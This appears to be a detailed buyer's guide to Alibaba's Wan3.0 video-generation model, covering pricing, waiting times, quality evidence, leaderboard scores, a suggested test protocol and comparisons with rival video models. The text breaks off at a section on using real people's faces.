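#### Four drafts and a final version

Each 480p draft costs $1.50, so four cost as much as the final clip. Those four are worth the money if they prevent at least one failed attempt at 1080p.

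If one in four 1080p attempts is usable without drafts, a usable clip takes four attempts on average and costs $24. If drafts improve the prompt so that half the attempts are usable, the average falls to two attempts and the total cost to $18, with $6 for the drafts and $12 for the 1080p attempts. But if half the attempts were usable without drafts and drafting raised this to three quarters, the average cost would rise from $12 to $14. Drafts therefore help most with difficult prompts.

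A seed probably won't reproduce the same clip at a higher resolution, so a user who picks the best of four drafts and orders it at 1080p may get a different and possibly worse clip. Drafts are still useful for checking whether the prompt's events fit into 30 seconds, whether the dialogue is too long, and whether the right character is holding the parcel.

Small text and distant faces may also look bad at 480p but acceptable at 1080p. Generating only the difficult shot at full resolution is a better test for these. Five seconds at 1080p cost $1.00, less than a 30-second draft.

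#### An edit

Alibaba bills video edits for both the input and the output. Editing a 10-second video into another 10-second video is therefore billed as 20 seconds and costs $4.00, twice as much as generating a new 10-second clip.

Editing is still the cheaper way to fix a small fault in a long clip. If the user cuts out the 3 seconds around the fault and edits only those, Alibaba bills for 6 seconds, or $1.20. Generating all 30 seconds again costs $6.00 and may introduce new faults.

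Extensions are expensive for the same reason. The output includes the original video, so Alibaba bills the original twice, once as source and once as part of the result. Adding *x* seconds to a video of *L* seconds is billed as 2*L* + *x* seconds. Adding 10 seconds to a 10-second video therefore costs $6.00, or 60 cents for each new second. If the user submits only the last 2 seconds of the video and joins the pieces in a video editor, the same addition costs $2.80.

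### Waiting times

Alibaba Cloud says a clip usually takes one to five minutes, but in the sample record in its API reference, a 5-second clip at 720p took 11 minutes and 58 seconds. The job began less than a tenth of a second after the developer submitted it, so the record gives no sign of a queue. The record dates from the first day of the beta, when the servers may have been overloaded. The example may also be invented.

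Two companies have published figures from their own services:

- OpenRouter reported a median wait of 168 seconds for prime in early December. Its median speed was 2.4 seconds of video per minute of waiting, so a typical clip was probably about 7 seconds long.
- Atlas Cloud reported 90 to 120 seconds of waiting for every 5 seconds of 1080p video at the end of August. That is 2.5 to 3.3 seconds of video per minute.

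At these speeds, a 30-second clip would take 9 to 12.5 minutes if the wait grows in proportion to length. This is only an extrapolation from shorter clips, but it suggests that Alibaba's figure of one to five minutes fits short clips better than the longest ones, and that a program should wait at least 15 minutes before treating a job as stuck.

A third figure is unreliable. EvoLink's *Wan3.0 Text-to-Video* includes a sample reply with an estimated time of 165 seconds for an 8-second clip. The reply is dated October 2025, long before Wan3.0 existed, so EvoLink probably reused an example from another model.

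These waits are normal for short clips. Higgsfield's *How Long Does AI Video Generation Take in 2026?* (2026) gives average waits of about 1.5 to 4 minutes for other video models, based on the company's own records from before Wan3.0's release.

Some requests also fail. Over three days in early December, OpenRouter measured 97.81% availability for prime, counting errors and empty replies as failures. Alibaba doesn't charge for failed requests, but a program has to detect them and send them again.

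### When prime is worth the extra money

Alibaba says prime differs from the standard version only in speed, although AdGreetz describes it as a higher-fidelity model for animating images. Customers who choose prime for better pictures will probably be disappointed.

At 1080p, prime costs 40% more than the standard version at Singapore's list prices and 50% more in Beijing. As long as the discount applies only to the standard version, prime costs twice as much in Singapore, at $8.40 for a 30-second clip instead of $4.20.

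It is unclear how much time prime saves. Alibaba gives no figure, and EvoLink promises neither a fixed speed-up nor a maximum wait. OpenRouter's measured speed for prime is slightly lower than the speed Atlas Cloud reported for Wan3.0 in August. These figures come from different months and probably from different mixes of resolutions, so prime may still be faster, but they don't support paying double for it. A developer can check for a few dollars by sending the same requests to both versions at the same time of day.

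EvoLink recommends prime when someone is waiting for the result, such as a client in a review session or an app user. The standard version makes more sense for a batch of clips that runs overnight. A possible compromise is to make the drafts on prime and the final clip on standard. Four 480p drafts on prime cost $8.16, and the final clip at the standard list price brings the total to $14.16, compared with $12.00 for using standard throughout.

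Prime may also be unavailable when demand is highest. If Alibaba runs short of computing capacity, it processes some prime requests with the standard model and charges the standard price. The reply to the developer's program includes a "served_model" field that shows which version made the clip. Without checking this field, anyone measuring prime's speed may include clips made by the standard model.

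## Judging the quality of what it produces

Wan3.0 is one of the leading models for turning a picture into a short clip, according to two rankings based on thousands of blind votes. The evidence on 30-second clips is much thinner and consists mostly of demonstrations that Alibaba selected, praise from unnamed customers, and a few tests by reviewers and resellers.

### Alibaba's claims and demonstrations

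Alibaba says that characters, props, voices and the layout of a space stay the same throughout the clip. It also promises that strangers in a crowd won't all look alike, which it calls 千人千面 ("a thousand people, a thousand faces"). 凤凰网科技 reported that people in a group scene are also supposed to show different and complex emotions. 第一财经 added that expressions are natural and restrained, and that small facial movements go together with those of the body. At the launch, eWeek noted that nobody had independently verified the claims about consistency, facial expressions and speech in several languages.

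The 第一财经 article also says that the sound quality and the accuracy of written text could be better. This criticism probably comes from Alibaba, because the page has the keyword 广告 ("advertising") and the article reads like company publicity. It is more believable than the praise, since a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product. The garbled chart labels in Alibaba's spreadsheet film support the point about text.

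Some of the strongest claims come from business customers who tested the model, whose comments 文少 relayed without naming them. They said that in a car chase, the people, vehicles and surroundings stayed consistent for 30 seconds, from the characters getting into the car to a stunt explosion. They said this didn't take repeated attempts, which Chinese users call 抽卡, "drawing cards", after games in which players pay for random prizes. Another test clip showed a girl with fine hair, reflections in her eyes and skin that didn't look like plastic, along with moving white gauze and light on water.

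A good clip shows that the model can make one, but not how often it does. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, someone who makes 20 attempts still has an 88% chance of getting at least one good clip to show (1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88). The customers' remark about retries would therefore be the most valuable part of their praise if it included the number of retries.

Alibaba's demonstrations may also differ technically from what a customer receives. Atlas Cloud measured the petrol-station film with the toothpick at 30.07 seconds, 1920 × 1072 pixels and 24 frames per second, but Alibaba promises customers 30 frames per second in its guide. Alibaba may have converted the file or made it with an earlier version of the model. Atlas Cloud also described the film as having no cuts, although the prompt specified fixed shots interrupted by sudden close-ups. Atlas Cloud probably meant that nobody had joined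 separate clips together, but it is also possible that Wan3.0 did not follow the prompt.

### Hands-on tests

APPSO, part of the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (ifanr), published a detailed early test, *Wan 3.0 有了自己的镜头美学* (2026), on the evening the beta opened.

The reviewer asked for a single-shot music video of about 20 seconds, with several dancers crossing in front of one another. This is difficult because a model can easily swap two people's features when one briefly hides the other. According to APPSO, each dancer's face, clothing and position stayed consistent, and the camera moved in time with the music.

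Another test started from a picture of a man with short black hair in a long black police coat. In the prompt, he had just learned that his pregnant wife had died. He had to show his reaction with only his face and body, moving from disbelief through pain and anger to firing a gun. His features and coat stayed the same. APPSO published the emotional instructions and left readers to judge the acting.

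The other clips included a Japanese-style cartoon about a schoolgirl running for the last tram, a martial-arts scene by a lake, and a giant turtle carrying pavilions through the clouds. The reviewer especially liked the lighting and camera work, which they thought looked like a director's choices rather than generic prettiness.

APPSO found that the sound did not always fit the picture, especially the sense of space in background noise. The same prompt gave different results each time, and the review doesn't give the number of attempts for any clip. Its general praise for consistency lists the same five qualities as the 第一财经 article, in the same order and almost the same words, so both probably took the list from Alibaba's publicity. The descriptions of individual clips and the complaint about sound are more useful.

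#### Comparisons on short clips

Atlas Cloud compared Wan3.0 with Seedance 2.0, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, in side-by-side tests. One test was a 5-second clip of an elderly man who lowers his newspaper, looks up, smiles and waves. His face and clothes stayed the same in Wan3.0's version, while his appearance drifted in Seedance 2.0's. Overall, Atlas Cloud judged the two models about equally good and Wan2.7 clearly a generation behind.

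The newspaper test may not be reliable. It covers one short clip, and the reviewer praised the consistency of "the room's details" although the picture shows the man on a park bench. Atlas Cloud also wrote in an article during the beta that it had no access to Wan3.0, and in another that its material on the model came from Alibaba's own publications. The company was selling access by the end of August, so the comparison may be genuine.

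#### Where continuity failed

The table puts these tests together with some described earlier.

| Clip | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Man with newspaper, 5 seconds (Atlas Cloud) | Face, clothes, surroundings | No change reported |
| Ramen chef in three shots, 10 seconds (Segmind) | Apron, lighting | No change reported |
| Dancers, about 20 seconds (APPSO) | Faces, clothes, positions | No change reported |
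| Alibaba's cartoon of the poet Wang Wei, 25 seconds | Drawing style | His black cap had turned pale blue by the 22nd second |
| Advertisement for glasses (AI-Driven Lab) | Not reported | The frame took three different shapes |

Five clips are too few to estimate a failure rate. But both failures involved an object rather than a face, and one was visible only late in the clip. Someone checking a 30-second clip should therefore look closely at hats, glasses and products in the last ten seconds, as well as the actor.

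#### Unwanted cuts

Wan3.0 sometimes adds cuts that the user didn't ask for. Scenario presents much the same behaviour as a strength, saying the model can divide one description into several shots with logical transitions and the same characters throughout. But Picsart says Wan3.0 makes one unbroken shot of up to 30 seconds.

If a prompt doesn't mention cuts, the model may add them. That may be welcome in a first draft of an advertisement, but a cut ruins a clip meant to show an unedited product demonstration.

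### Early reception

Early reactions from journalists and creators ranged from enthusiastic to cautious. APPSO was more impressed by the look of the clips than by the new specifications, and considered the improved editing important because creators could fix a few bad seconds and keep the rest. eWeek saw the model as more of a business productivity tool than a creative experiment, and warned that a low price doesn't show which model gives better results.

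Companies with a commercial interest in video models wrote many of the other reviews. Picsart, which offers Wan3.0 to its users, says on-screen text is one of the model's stronger areas in fact-heavy clips. It gives no test results, and the claim conflicts with both the weakness 第一财经 reported and the faulty charts. Dreamina's *Wan 3.0 Review* comes from a ByteDance service that competes with Wan3.0, so its praise is more surprising. It praises the document input, the easy start and the doubled clip length, but these features don't show that the clips look good.

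The favourable comments about its use in film and advertising come from the unnamed customers quoted above. Much better evidence would be a director's account of a finished production that included the number of attempts and the amount of later editing.

Some pages presented as reviews of Wan3.0 can't be about that model. Flowith's page from March scored it 8 out of 10 for consistency over time and listed a maximum length of about 10 seconds at 720p, far below the real limit of 30 seconds. Readers can quickly identify such pages by checking the date and the stated clip length.

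### How a blind preference ranking works

In a blind preference ranking, voters see two clips without knowing which models made them and choose the one they prefer. In image-to-video rankings, both models start from the same picture. The organisers calculate each model's score from thousands of votes.

The scores usually follow the Elo system, which chess players use. If models A and B have scores *R*_A and *R*_B, the expected share of votes for A is:

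P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

For a lead of 50 points, 10^(−50/400) is 0.75, so the expected share is 1 / 1.75, or 57%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and equal scores give 50%.

A computer can calculate the scores from the votes. If there were only two models and one won 57 of 100 votes, the formula would put it 49 points ahead. With more models, the computer looks for the set of scores that best fits all the results. Two models can therefore be scored relative to each other even if voters never compared them directly, as long as voters compared both with some of the same models. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes its use in ranking website-building models on Arena, a public voting platform, and Arena's video scores probably come from the same method.

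Only the differences between scores matter, since adding 500 points to every model's score would leave all the expected shares unchanged. The organisers therefore choose a reference point. The testing company Artificial Analysis, for example, fixed the score of an older model, Kling 3.0 Pro, at 1,000 in its October ranking. That model scored 1,071 in August on a different scale, so the drop doesn't mean its clips got worse.

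### Wan3.0's place in the rankings

According to eWeek, the technology site The Next Web noted at launch that Wan3.0 had no independent benchmark results. In late August, Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* ranked Wan2.7 ninth and still didn't list Wan3.0. By late October, both Artificial Analysis and Arena had ranked Wan3.0.

| Ranking | Place | Score | Votes on Wan3.0 | Leader |
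|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, late October | 5th | 1,127 ± 16 | 5,144 | MiniMax H3, 1,140 |
| Arena, late October | 3rd | 1,480 ± 11 | 3,442 | MiniMax H3, 1,495 |
| Arena (2026), 1 December | 6th | 1,483 | Not given | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 1,510 |

The votes aren't precise enough to place Wan3.0 exactly fifth. Artificial Analysis gives it a range of first to seventh place because the margins of error of the top seven models overlap. It is more accurate to say that Wan3.0 was one of seven leading models, with a clear gap below them.

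On Arena, Wan3.0 fell from third to sixth in about five weeks, although its score rose by 3 points. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash and the Chinese model Kling 4.0 entered the list above it, and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 also ranked above it in December. Descriptions of Wan3.0 as "a top-three model" may therefore be out of date.

The Elo formula shows how much these differences matter to a viewer:

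| Wan3.0 compared with | Difference in score | Expected share of votes for Wan3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Arena, December) | −27 | 46% |
| MiniMax H3 (Artificial Analysis, October) | −13 | 48% |
| FLUX 3 (Artificial Analysis, October) | +41 | 56% |
| Wan2.7 (Arena, December) | +54 | 58% |
| Google's Veo 3.1 (Artificial Analysis, October) | +99 | 64% |
| Wan2.2 (Arena, October) | +310 | 86% |

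Voters would still prefer the older Wan2.7 in 42% of comparisons, so "a generation behind" exaggerates the difference for short clips made from a picture. The main reasons to upgrade may be the longer clips and document input, which these votes don't measure. The difference from Wan2.2 is much larger, which matters to anyone considering that free, open model.

PonPon's *AI Video Benchmarks Explained* recommends treating models within 30 to 50 points of each other as essentially tied. This is sensible practical advice, but it conflates whether a lead is real with whether it is large. Wan3.0's 41-point lead over FLUX 3 is probably real because it is larger than the margins of error, but it is small enough that a viewer would prefer FLUX 3 almost as often. Price or a missing feature can easily matter more.

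For its ranking of videos with sound, Artificial Analysis uses only evaluators it has checked, while Arena lets the public vote. Wan3.0 does well with both groups, so its position is less likely to depend on the taste of one.

### What the votes don't measure

The results above are only for animating a starting picture, not for making clips from text alone, reference material or documents. Artificial Analysis ranks text-to-video separately and has already moved that ranking to a newer version, as its *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* shows. A new image-to-video version with different prompts is also on the way, and its scores may not be comparable with the October ones.

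The clips that voters judge are probably much shorter than 30 seconds. Arena gives a median cost of $2.00 for a Wan3.0 video, which at Alibaba's list price buys 10 seconds at 1080p or 20 seconds at 720p. Artificial Analysis' *Video Model Comparisons* measures speed and price using 5-second clips at 720p where it can. A voter who watched only the first 10 seconds of the Wang Wei cartoon might not have seen the cap change colour.

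Voters also judge each pair by overall preference. Someone may choose a beautiful clip with the wrong price on a shop sign over a dull clip with the right one, because voters aren't asked to check the price. The score also doesn't measure how bad the losing clip was. A model that makes excellent clips but ruins one in three could win most votes against a model that reliably makes slightly duller ones, and still be the worse choice for someone with a deadline.

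Benchmarks that score different qualities separately can show which part of a clip failed. *VABench* (2025) does this for video with sound, using 15 measures. It tests models that start from text or an image, and it also covers stereo sound. The measures include how well the sound matches the picture and the prompt, whether sound and picture are synchronised, and whether lip movements fit the words. Prepared questions about the picture and sound check other details. The subjects range from animals and music to physical events whose sound has to come at the right moment.

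These measures cover the weakness that APPSO noticed. A clip could get a high mark for lip movements and a low one for background noise, whereas a single vote would combine the two. But *VABench* appeared eight months before the Wan3.0 beta, and it isn't designed to check whether a coat or a room stays the same over 30 seconds and several cuts.

### A ten-prompt test for buyers

A buyer can test Wan3.0 with ten prompts and three attempts at each, for a total of 30 clips. Prompts from the buyer's own work are best, but this set covers the main claims and known faults:

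| Prompt | What to check |
|---|---|
| A teacher explains a card trick to the camera in one 30-second shot, with the words typed out | Unwanted cuts, lip movements |
| Eight strangers wait for a lift and react differently when it breaks down | Varied faces and expressions |
| A woman leaves a kitchen with a red bag and returns ten seconds later | The same woman and bag after an absence |
| A man repairs a bicycle in six 5-second shots | Timing of cuts, tools and room |
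| Two cars race through a town until one hits a fruit stall | Continuity during fast movement |
| Three dancers repeatedly change places | Swapped faces or clothes |
| The buyer's product turns on a table, with reference images supplied | Shape, colour and logo |
| A baker hangs up a sign reading "Rye bread 4.20" | Exact words and numbers |
| A ball bounces away down a long corridor | A sound for each bounce, getting fainter |
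| A typical job from the buyer's own company | Whether the clip would be fit to use |

All clips should be 30 seconds long and at the resolution the buyer needs. Only the seed should change between the three attempts. Prompt rewriting should be off.

Each clip gets a mark from 0 to 2 in five categories:

- **Faces:** the right people, with the same features throughout
- **Instructions:** every requested action, in the right order
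- **Cuts:** shots that begin and end where the prompt says
- **Sound:** clear speech, and noises that fit the picture
- **On-screen text:** correct words, and no writing that the prompt didn't ask for

A score of 2 means no noticeable fault, 1 means a fault that a small edit could fix, and 0 means the clip is unusable. A clip without people or text gets a 2 in that category if the prompt didn't ask for any. The scorer should watch once at normal speed with sound, then pause at the start, after each cut, and near the end to compare faces and objects.

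The total mark matters less than the number of clips without a 0. At Alibaba's Singapore list price, 30 clips at 1080p cost $180. If 12 are usable, each usable clip costs $15 instead of the advertised $6. Running the test at 480p costs $45, but the marks for text and distant faces won't apply to 1080p.

Three attempts also help distinguish bad luck from a bad prompt. If one of the three fails, trying again is reasonable. If all three leave out the same action, the buyer should rewrite the prompt or split it across two clips.

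Thirty clips give only a rough success rate. If 12 are usable, the measured rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 58%. The uncertainty is even greater because three attempts at an easy prompt tend to succeed together. The test can show that a model is unsuitable for a job, but it can't distinguish between two models of similar quality.

In a comparison with another model, someone other than the scorer should rename the files and shuffle them. The prompts and scored clips are worth keeping, because repeating the test later can show whether Alibaba's updates have made the clips better or worse.

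## Choosing between Wan3.0 and other video models

At least three leading models could make a 30-second clip from one request in December 2026: Wan3.0, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, and Kling 4.0 from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. MiniMax's H3 and Google's Gemini Omni make shorter clips, but each has an advantage that may matter more to some buyers than clip length. Alibaba also sells a second video model, HappyHorse.

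### The current versions

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July, six days before the Wan3.0 beta. Seedance 3.0 may follow in late December, but the date is uncertain because TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) relies on a post by the filmmaker Junie Lau. A buyer who doesn't need a model before January may want to wait.

Kuaishou launched Kling 4.0 on 15 October (杨, 2026, *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出*). The API followed on 21 October, with access widening gradually to customers worldwide (温, 2026, *Kling 4.0 API正式首发上线*). Kling 4.0 Flash, a cheaper and faster version, makes clips of up to 20 seconds at 720p.

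H3, also sold as Hailuo 3.0, is an open-weight model from the Chinese AI company MiniMax. It makes clips of up to 15 seconds at 2K.

Google has two lines of video models, Veo and the newer Gemini Omni, and has said that Omni will replace Veo in its Gemini app. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* gives that version's release date as 27 August. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash has since appeared at the top of Arena's ranking. The table below uses the limits for 1.1, which may have changed in 1.2.

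OpenAI's Sora is no longer an option. Digital Applied (2026) reported in May that the app had closed on 26 April and that the API would end on 24 September. In late September, 杨 wrote in *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0* that the project had closed and that some of its customers had moved to Chinese services.

### The models side by side

A dash means that there was no reliable public figure. Prices are in US dollars and exclude temporary discounts.

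| | Wan3.0 | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Kling 4.0 | Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | HappyHorse 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest clip in one request | 30 s | 30 s | 15 s | 30 s | 10 s | — |
| Highest resolution | 1080p | 4K | 2K | 4K announced, 1080p on sale | 4K | — |
| Sound | Yes | Yes | Stereo | Stereo | Yes | Yes |
| Inputs besides text | 10 images, 5 videos, 5 recordings, 1 document or webpage | 30 images, 10 videos, 10 recordings | 9 images, 3 videos, 3 recordings | 15 in total: images, videos, saved characters or objects, voices | 10 images, 3 videos | 9 character images |
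| Price per second | $0.10 at 720p | About $0.23 at 720p | About $0.12 at 2K | — | $0.10 at 720p | — |
| Weights | Closed | Closed | Open, but not everywhere | Closed | Closed | — |
| Where to get it | Model Studio, Wan website, Qwen app | Jimeng, Doubao Pro, API | MiniMax, resellers, download | Kling, API, Adobe Firefly | Google Cloud, Gemini API | Own website, Model Studio, Qwen Cloud |

Most of the limits come from the makers, but H3's limits on the number of reference files come from DomoAI (2026), an animation platform that sells access to H3.

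ByteDance's pricing unit makes Seedance hard to compare with models that charge by the second. Segmind's *Seedance 2.5 Pricing* and Pika's *Seedance 2.5* give the same formula for the number of tokens in a clip:

Tokens = width × height × frames per second × seconds / 1,024

Seedance 2.5 probably generates 24 frames per second. CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0* (2026) put a 15-second clip from Seedance 2.0 at about 308,880 tokens, which fits 24 frames per second at slightly under 1280 × 720 pixels. At that rate, one second of full 720p video uses 21,600 tokens, which costs 23 cents at the $10.70 per million tokens listed on Vercel's *Seedance 2.5* page.

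The price for H3 is less certain because it comes from an anonymous comparison page, *MiniMax H3*, which gives about 0.8 yuan per second at 2K. MiniMax advertises a 2K price below a third of the price of "mainstream models". Those models can't include Wan3.0 if the anonymous figure is right, since 0.8 yuan is two-thirds of Wan3.0's Beijing price for 1080p.

### What the table leaves out

#### One pass or several

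The first row counts only what a model makes in one request. Several makers also advertise much longer videos, which users make with an extension tool. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) promises videos of several minutes through repeated extensions. Kuaishou has announced extensions of up to 2 minutes for Kling 4.0, but Morphic's *Kling 4.0* page still lists them as coming soon. Atlas Cloud notes that a 40-second story in Gemini Omni requires four linked 10-second clips.

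A model extends a video by generating each new piece from the existing footage, though the result can look continuous. If a jacket has lost a button by the end of the first piece, the next will probably continue without it. Generating the whole clip in a single pass doesn't guarantee consistency either, but the model can at least fit all parts of the action to each other.

Extensions can also cost more than new clips. Segmind bills for the full source video as well as the output, but at a lower rate per token. If that rate applies to both, adding 30 seconds to a 30-second Seedance clip costs about $8.73 at 720p, while a new 30-second clip costs $7.30. Wan3.0 cannot extend a 30-second clip.

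People still edit shots together when long clips are available. For example, DomoAI promoted Seedance 2.5 with an 80-second film that its creator assembled from several generated shots.

#### 2K for 15 seconds or 1080p for 30

H3 can generate up to 15 seconds of video at 2K, while Wan3.0 can generate up to 30 seconds at 1080p. H3 is better for shots where resolution matters, such as a close-up of a watch on a large screen, and Wan3.0 is better for stories that need the extra time.

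"2K" can mean 2048 × 1080 pixels, which is 7% more than 1080p, or 2560 × 1440, which is 78% more. Even at the larger size, a 15-second 2K clip contains fewer pixels in total than a 30-second 1080p clip at the same frame rate.

How a model reaches its top resolution also matters. H3 first makes a low-resolution version, then generates it again at 2K using the user's original prompt and reference files. MiniMax says this recovers small text and fine details that ordinary enlargement can only approximate. That is plausible, because a logo may be sharp in the reference picture but only a smudge in the low-resolution video. According to Atlas Cloud, Gemini Omni produces 4K by enlarging a smaller video.

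Seedance 2.5 generates 4K video directly. The launch version was limited to 1080p, and in October ByteDance gave 20 studios and directors early access to 4K, as EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026) reported. ByteDance opened the 4K API to everyone on 16 November, according to DoNews' *进剧组、入片场、登银幕*. Segmind's price list ends at 1080p, so some resellers may not offer 4K yet.

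It is unclear whether Kling 4.0 supports 4K yet. According to 杨's launch report, it "will support" 4K, and Morphic lists 4K for the model but sells it only at 720p and 1080p. The older Kling 3.0 has had native 4K since 23 April, according to Kling AI (2026), but its clips last at most 15 seconds.

#### Which price tier

Comparing prices per second requires knowing the resolution and the version. Digital Applied found prices from $0.03 to $0.50 across three platforms in May. Google Cloud charges $0.10 per second for Gemini Omni Flash, the same as Wan3.0's list price at 720p. Wan3.0 looks far cheaper than Google in eWeek's August comparison because eWeek used Veo 3.1's standard tier, for which Google charged $0.40.

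Google charges a third as much for a 360p draft on Omni as for 720p video. *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash pricing* (Adi, 2026) puts 4K at about nine times the 360p rate, which works out to about 30 cents per second. Google offers no free tier and no discount for large batches.

Seedance costs less in China than its dollar prices suggest. ByteDance charged 46 yuan per million tokens for Seedance 2.0, and APIYI's *Seedance 2.5 Is Live* (2026) says Seedance 2.5 costs about the same. At that rate, a 30-second clip at 720p would cost about 30 yuan, compared with 18 yuan for Wan3.0 in Beijing. 钛媒体's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价* reported in September that Seedance's prices had begun to fall, so the difference may have narrowed.

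### The cost of a 30-second advertisement

Suppose a company wants a 30-second advertisement in which the camera follows a waiter from the kitchen to a table without a cut. At 720p, one successful attempt costs:

| | Wan3.0 | Seedance 2.5 | Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips needed | One of 30 s | One of 30 s | Three of 10 s |
| Joins | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Calculation | 30 × $0.10 | 648,000 tokens at $10.70 per million | 3 × $1.01 |
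| Total | $3.00 | $6.93 | $3.03 |

Wan3.0 and Gemini Omni cost almost the same, but the Omni version has two joins where the waiter's speed, the light or the background noise could change. H3 would need two clips and one join, for about 24 yuan ($3.60) at 2K. The price difference between the two 30-second models is larger at 1080p, where Wan3.0 costs $6.00 and Seedance costs almost $18 at Segmind's rate.

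Retries can favour the shorter clips, because a mistake spoils only 10 seconds instead of 30. As an illustration, suppose that any 10-second stretch turns out well four times in five, whichever model makes it. A full 30-second take then succeeds with a probability of 0.8³, or 51%, and the average cost of a good one on Wan3.0 is:

$3.00 / 0.512 = $5.86

On Omni, the three clips would cost an average of $3.79 together if the joins always worked. If the second and third clips also have to match the one before, and do so with probability *m*, the average becomes:

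$1.01 × (1 + 2/*m*) / 0.8

This equals Wan3.0's $5.86 when *m* is about 0.55, so on these assumptions Omni is cheaper if more than about 55% of the joins work. The real success rates could be very different, but a buyer can estimate them from a small test.

Labour can easily cost more than generating the video. An editor who earns $30 an hour and spends 20 minutes hiding the joins would add $10, which is more than the average cost of the video on either model.

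Most advertisements have cuts, which makes joining clips much easier. If the first clip ends in the kitchen and the second begins at the table, viewers expect the picture to change. The waiter and the dish still have to look the same, so each request needs the same reference images. A 10-second limit is hardly a disadvantage for an advertisement with six short shots.

### Why Alibaba has both Wan and HappyHorse

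Alibaba doesn't appear to have explained why it keeps two lines of video models, Wan and HappyHorse. It launched HappyHorse 1.1 on 22 June, about six weeks before the Wan3.0 beta, and there is no sign of a later version. IT之家's *阿里巴巴发布视频生成模型 HappyHorse 1.1* (2026) lists Alibaba's claims that version 1.1 improves on the movement, consistency, picture quality and sound of version 1.0. Developers can choose between Wan3.0 and HappyHorse 1.1 on Model Studio.

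Alibaba has tied HappyHorse closely to film and entertainment. When it launched HappyHorse 1.1, it opened a filmmaking contest with its entertainment group, 虎鲸文娱 (Hujing). HappyHorse footage had to make up at least half of each entry's running time, according to 财经网's *HappyHorse 1.1上线，阿里携百万商单同步启动“HorsePower · AI影像大赛”* (2026). Prizes included commercial commissions worth up to 1 million yuan and a chance to work on a fantasy production by director Zhang Jizhong. An analyst quoted in 东方财富网's *虎鲸文娱联合阿里打造AI影视生态核心枢纽* (2026) saw this as a way to link Alibaba's AI to its entertainment business, from making videos to earning money from them.

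The division isn't strict. ITBear's *阿里HappyHorse 1.1视频生成模型升级* (2026) says HappyHorse can take nine character reference images at once and preserve product details and brand elements, which is useful for online shops. Posttoday's *HappyHorse 1.1 โมเดลสร้างวีดีโอจาก Alibaba ที่ใกล้เคียง Seedance* (2026) calls it a low-cost model for businesses that comes close to Seedance 2.0. Alibaba also promotes Wan3.0 for short dramas and advertising.

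Alibaba most likely wants two teams and two brands competing in a market where the leader changes every few months. Contest winners were promised early access to future HappyHorse versions, so in June Alibaba evidently meant to continue the line. According to 杨's September article, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were also among the investors in a third competitor, Kling, which raised $2.8 billion in July.

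The clearest reasons to choose Wan3.0 are its document input and its ability to generate clips of up to 30 seconds. HappyHorse is worth testing for a short scene or product film that depends on a few recurring characters. Buyers should check its current clip length and price in Model Studio first.

### Which model to choose

#### A single long take

Wan3.0 is the best model to try first, mainly because of its price. Three 30-second attempts at 1080p on Wan3.0 cost about as much as one on Seedance 2.5. If none of them works, Seedance is a sensible second choice, since Arena's voters ranked it slightly higher, though they were probably judging much shorter clips.

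Kling 4.0 is better for a shot that has to match particular images partway through. It accepts up to ten keyframes, which are images that set how the clip should look at chosen moments, while Wan3.0 lets users set only the first and last frames. In Morphic's example, the first keyframe is a packed suitcase, the fifth is a train door and the tenth is a beach. Adobe users can use Kling 4.0 inside Firefly, Adobe's AI service, and continue editing there.

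#### A clip from a document

Wan3.0 is the only model in the table whose listed inputs include slide decks, spreadsheets and webpages. Google's page for Omni lists plain-text files, so a user could submit a report's text without its layout or charts. With any other model, a user can have a chatbot write a script from the document and use it as the prompt. This takes longer but lets the user correct factual errors before paying for a clip.

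#### The highest resolution

Seedance 2.5 is the best choice for 4K because it generates 4K natively and allows clips of up to 30 seconds. If Vercel's rate applies to 4K, a 30-second clip would use 5.8 million tokens and cost about $62, compared with about $9 for three 10-second clips on Omni. Omni's 4K is upscaled, but that is good enough for screens where viewers won't notice the difference. Kling 3.0 also generates native 4K, in clips of up to 15 seconds.

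Buyers who plan to release a Seedance film should also consider the film studios' copyright dispute with ByteDance.

#### Running the model on one's own machines

H3 is the obvious choice where MiniMax permits it. MiniMax excludes the EU, the UK, South Korea and the US from the open release. On the download page, it attributes this to unsettled rules on AI video and, in the US, to copyright proceedings involving the company. Companies in these places can ask for separate permission or use H3 through MiniMax's servers.

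Otherwise, Wan2.2 is the safer choice because its licence is permissive. However, its clips are silent and last 5 seconds, so a 30-second film would need six of them and a separate soundtrack.

#### The lowest price

Omni is cheaper for rough drafts, at about 3.3 cents per second in 360p, compared with 5 cents for Wan3.0 in 480p. Atlas Cloud has advertised a developer version of H3 from 2 cents per second after a 60% discount, but buyers should check its resolution and what happens when the offer ends.

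Wan3.0 and Omni have the same list price for finished video at 720p, but Alibaba's temporary 30% discount makes Wan3.0 cheaper, at 7 cents per second. H3 appears to be the cheapest above 1080p, if its unofficial price is correct.

#### Restrictions on where data may go

Running a model on the company's own machines is the only complete solution, because the files never have to leave those machines. The company can use H3 or, in the countries MiniMax excludes, Wan2.2.

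Buying from an American or European company doesn't necessarily keep the data in the US or Europe. Vercel is American, but according to its page, use of Seedance 2.5 is subject to ByteDance's terms and privacy policies. Google lists only a "global" region for Omni 1.1 Flash, so it may process files outside the buyer's country, like Wan3.0 in Frankfurt.

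## Using a real person's face or voice

Wan3.0 can place a real person in a scene that never happened and have them speak in their own voice. Alibaba's API does not require proof that the person agreed. The user has to get permission and, in many places, label the clip.

### Objections at the launch

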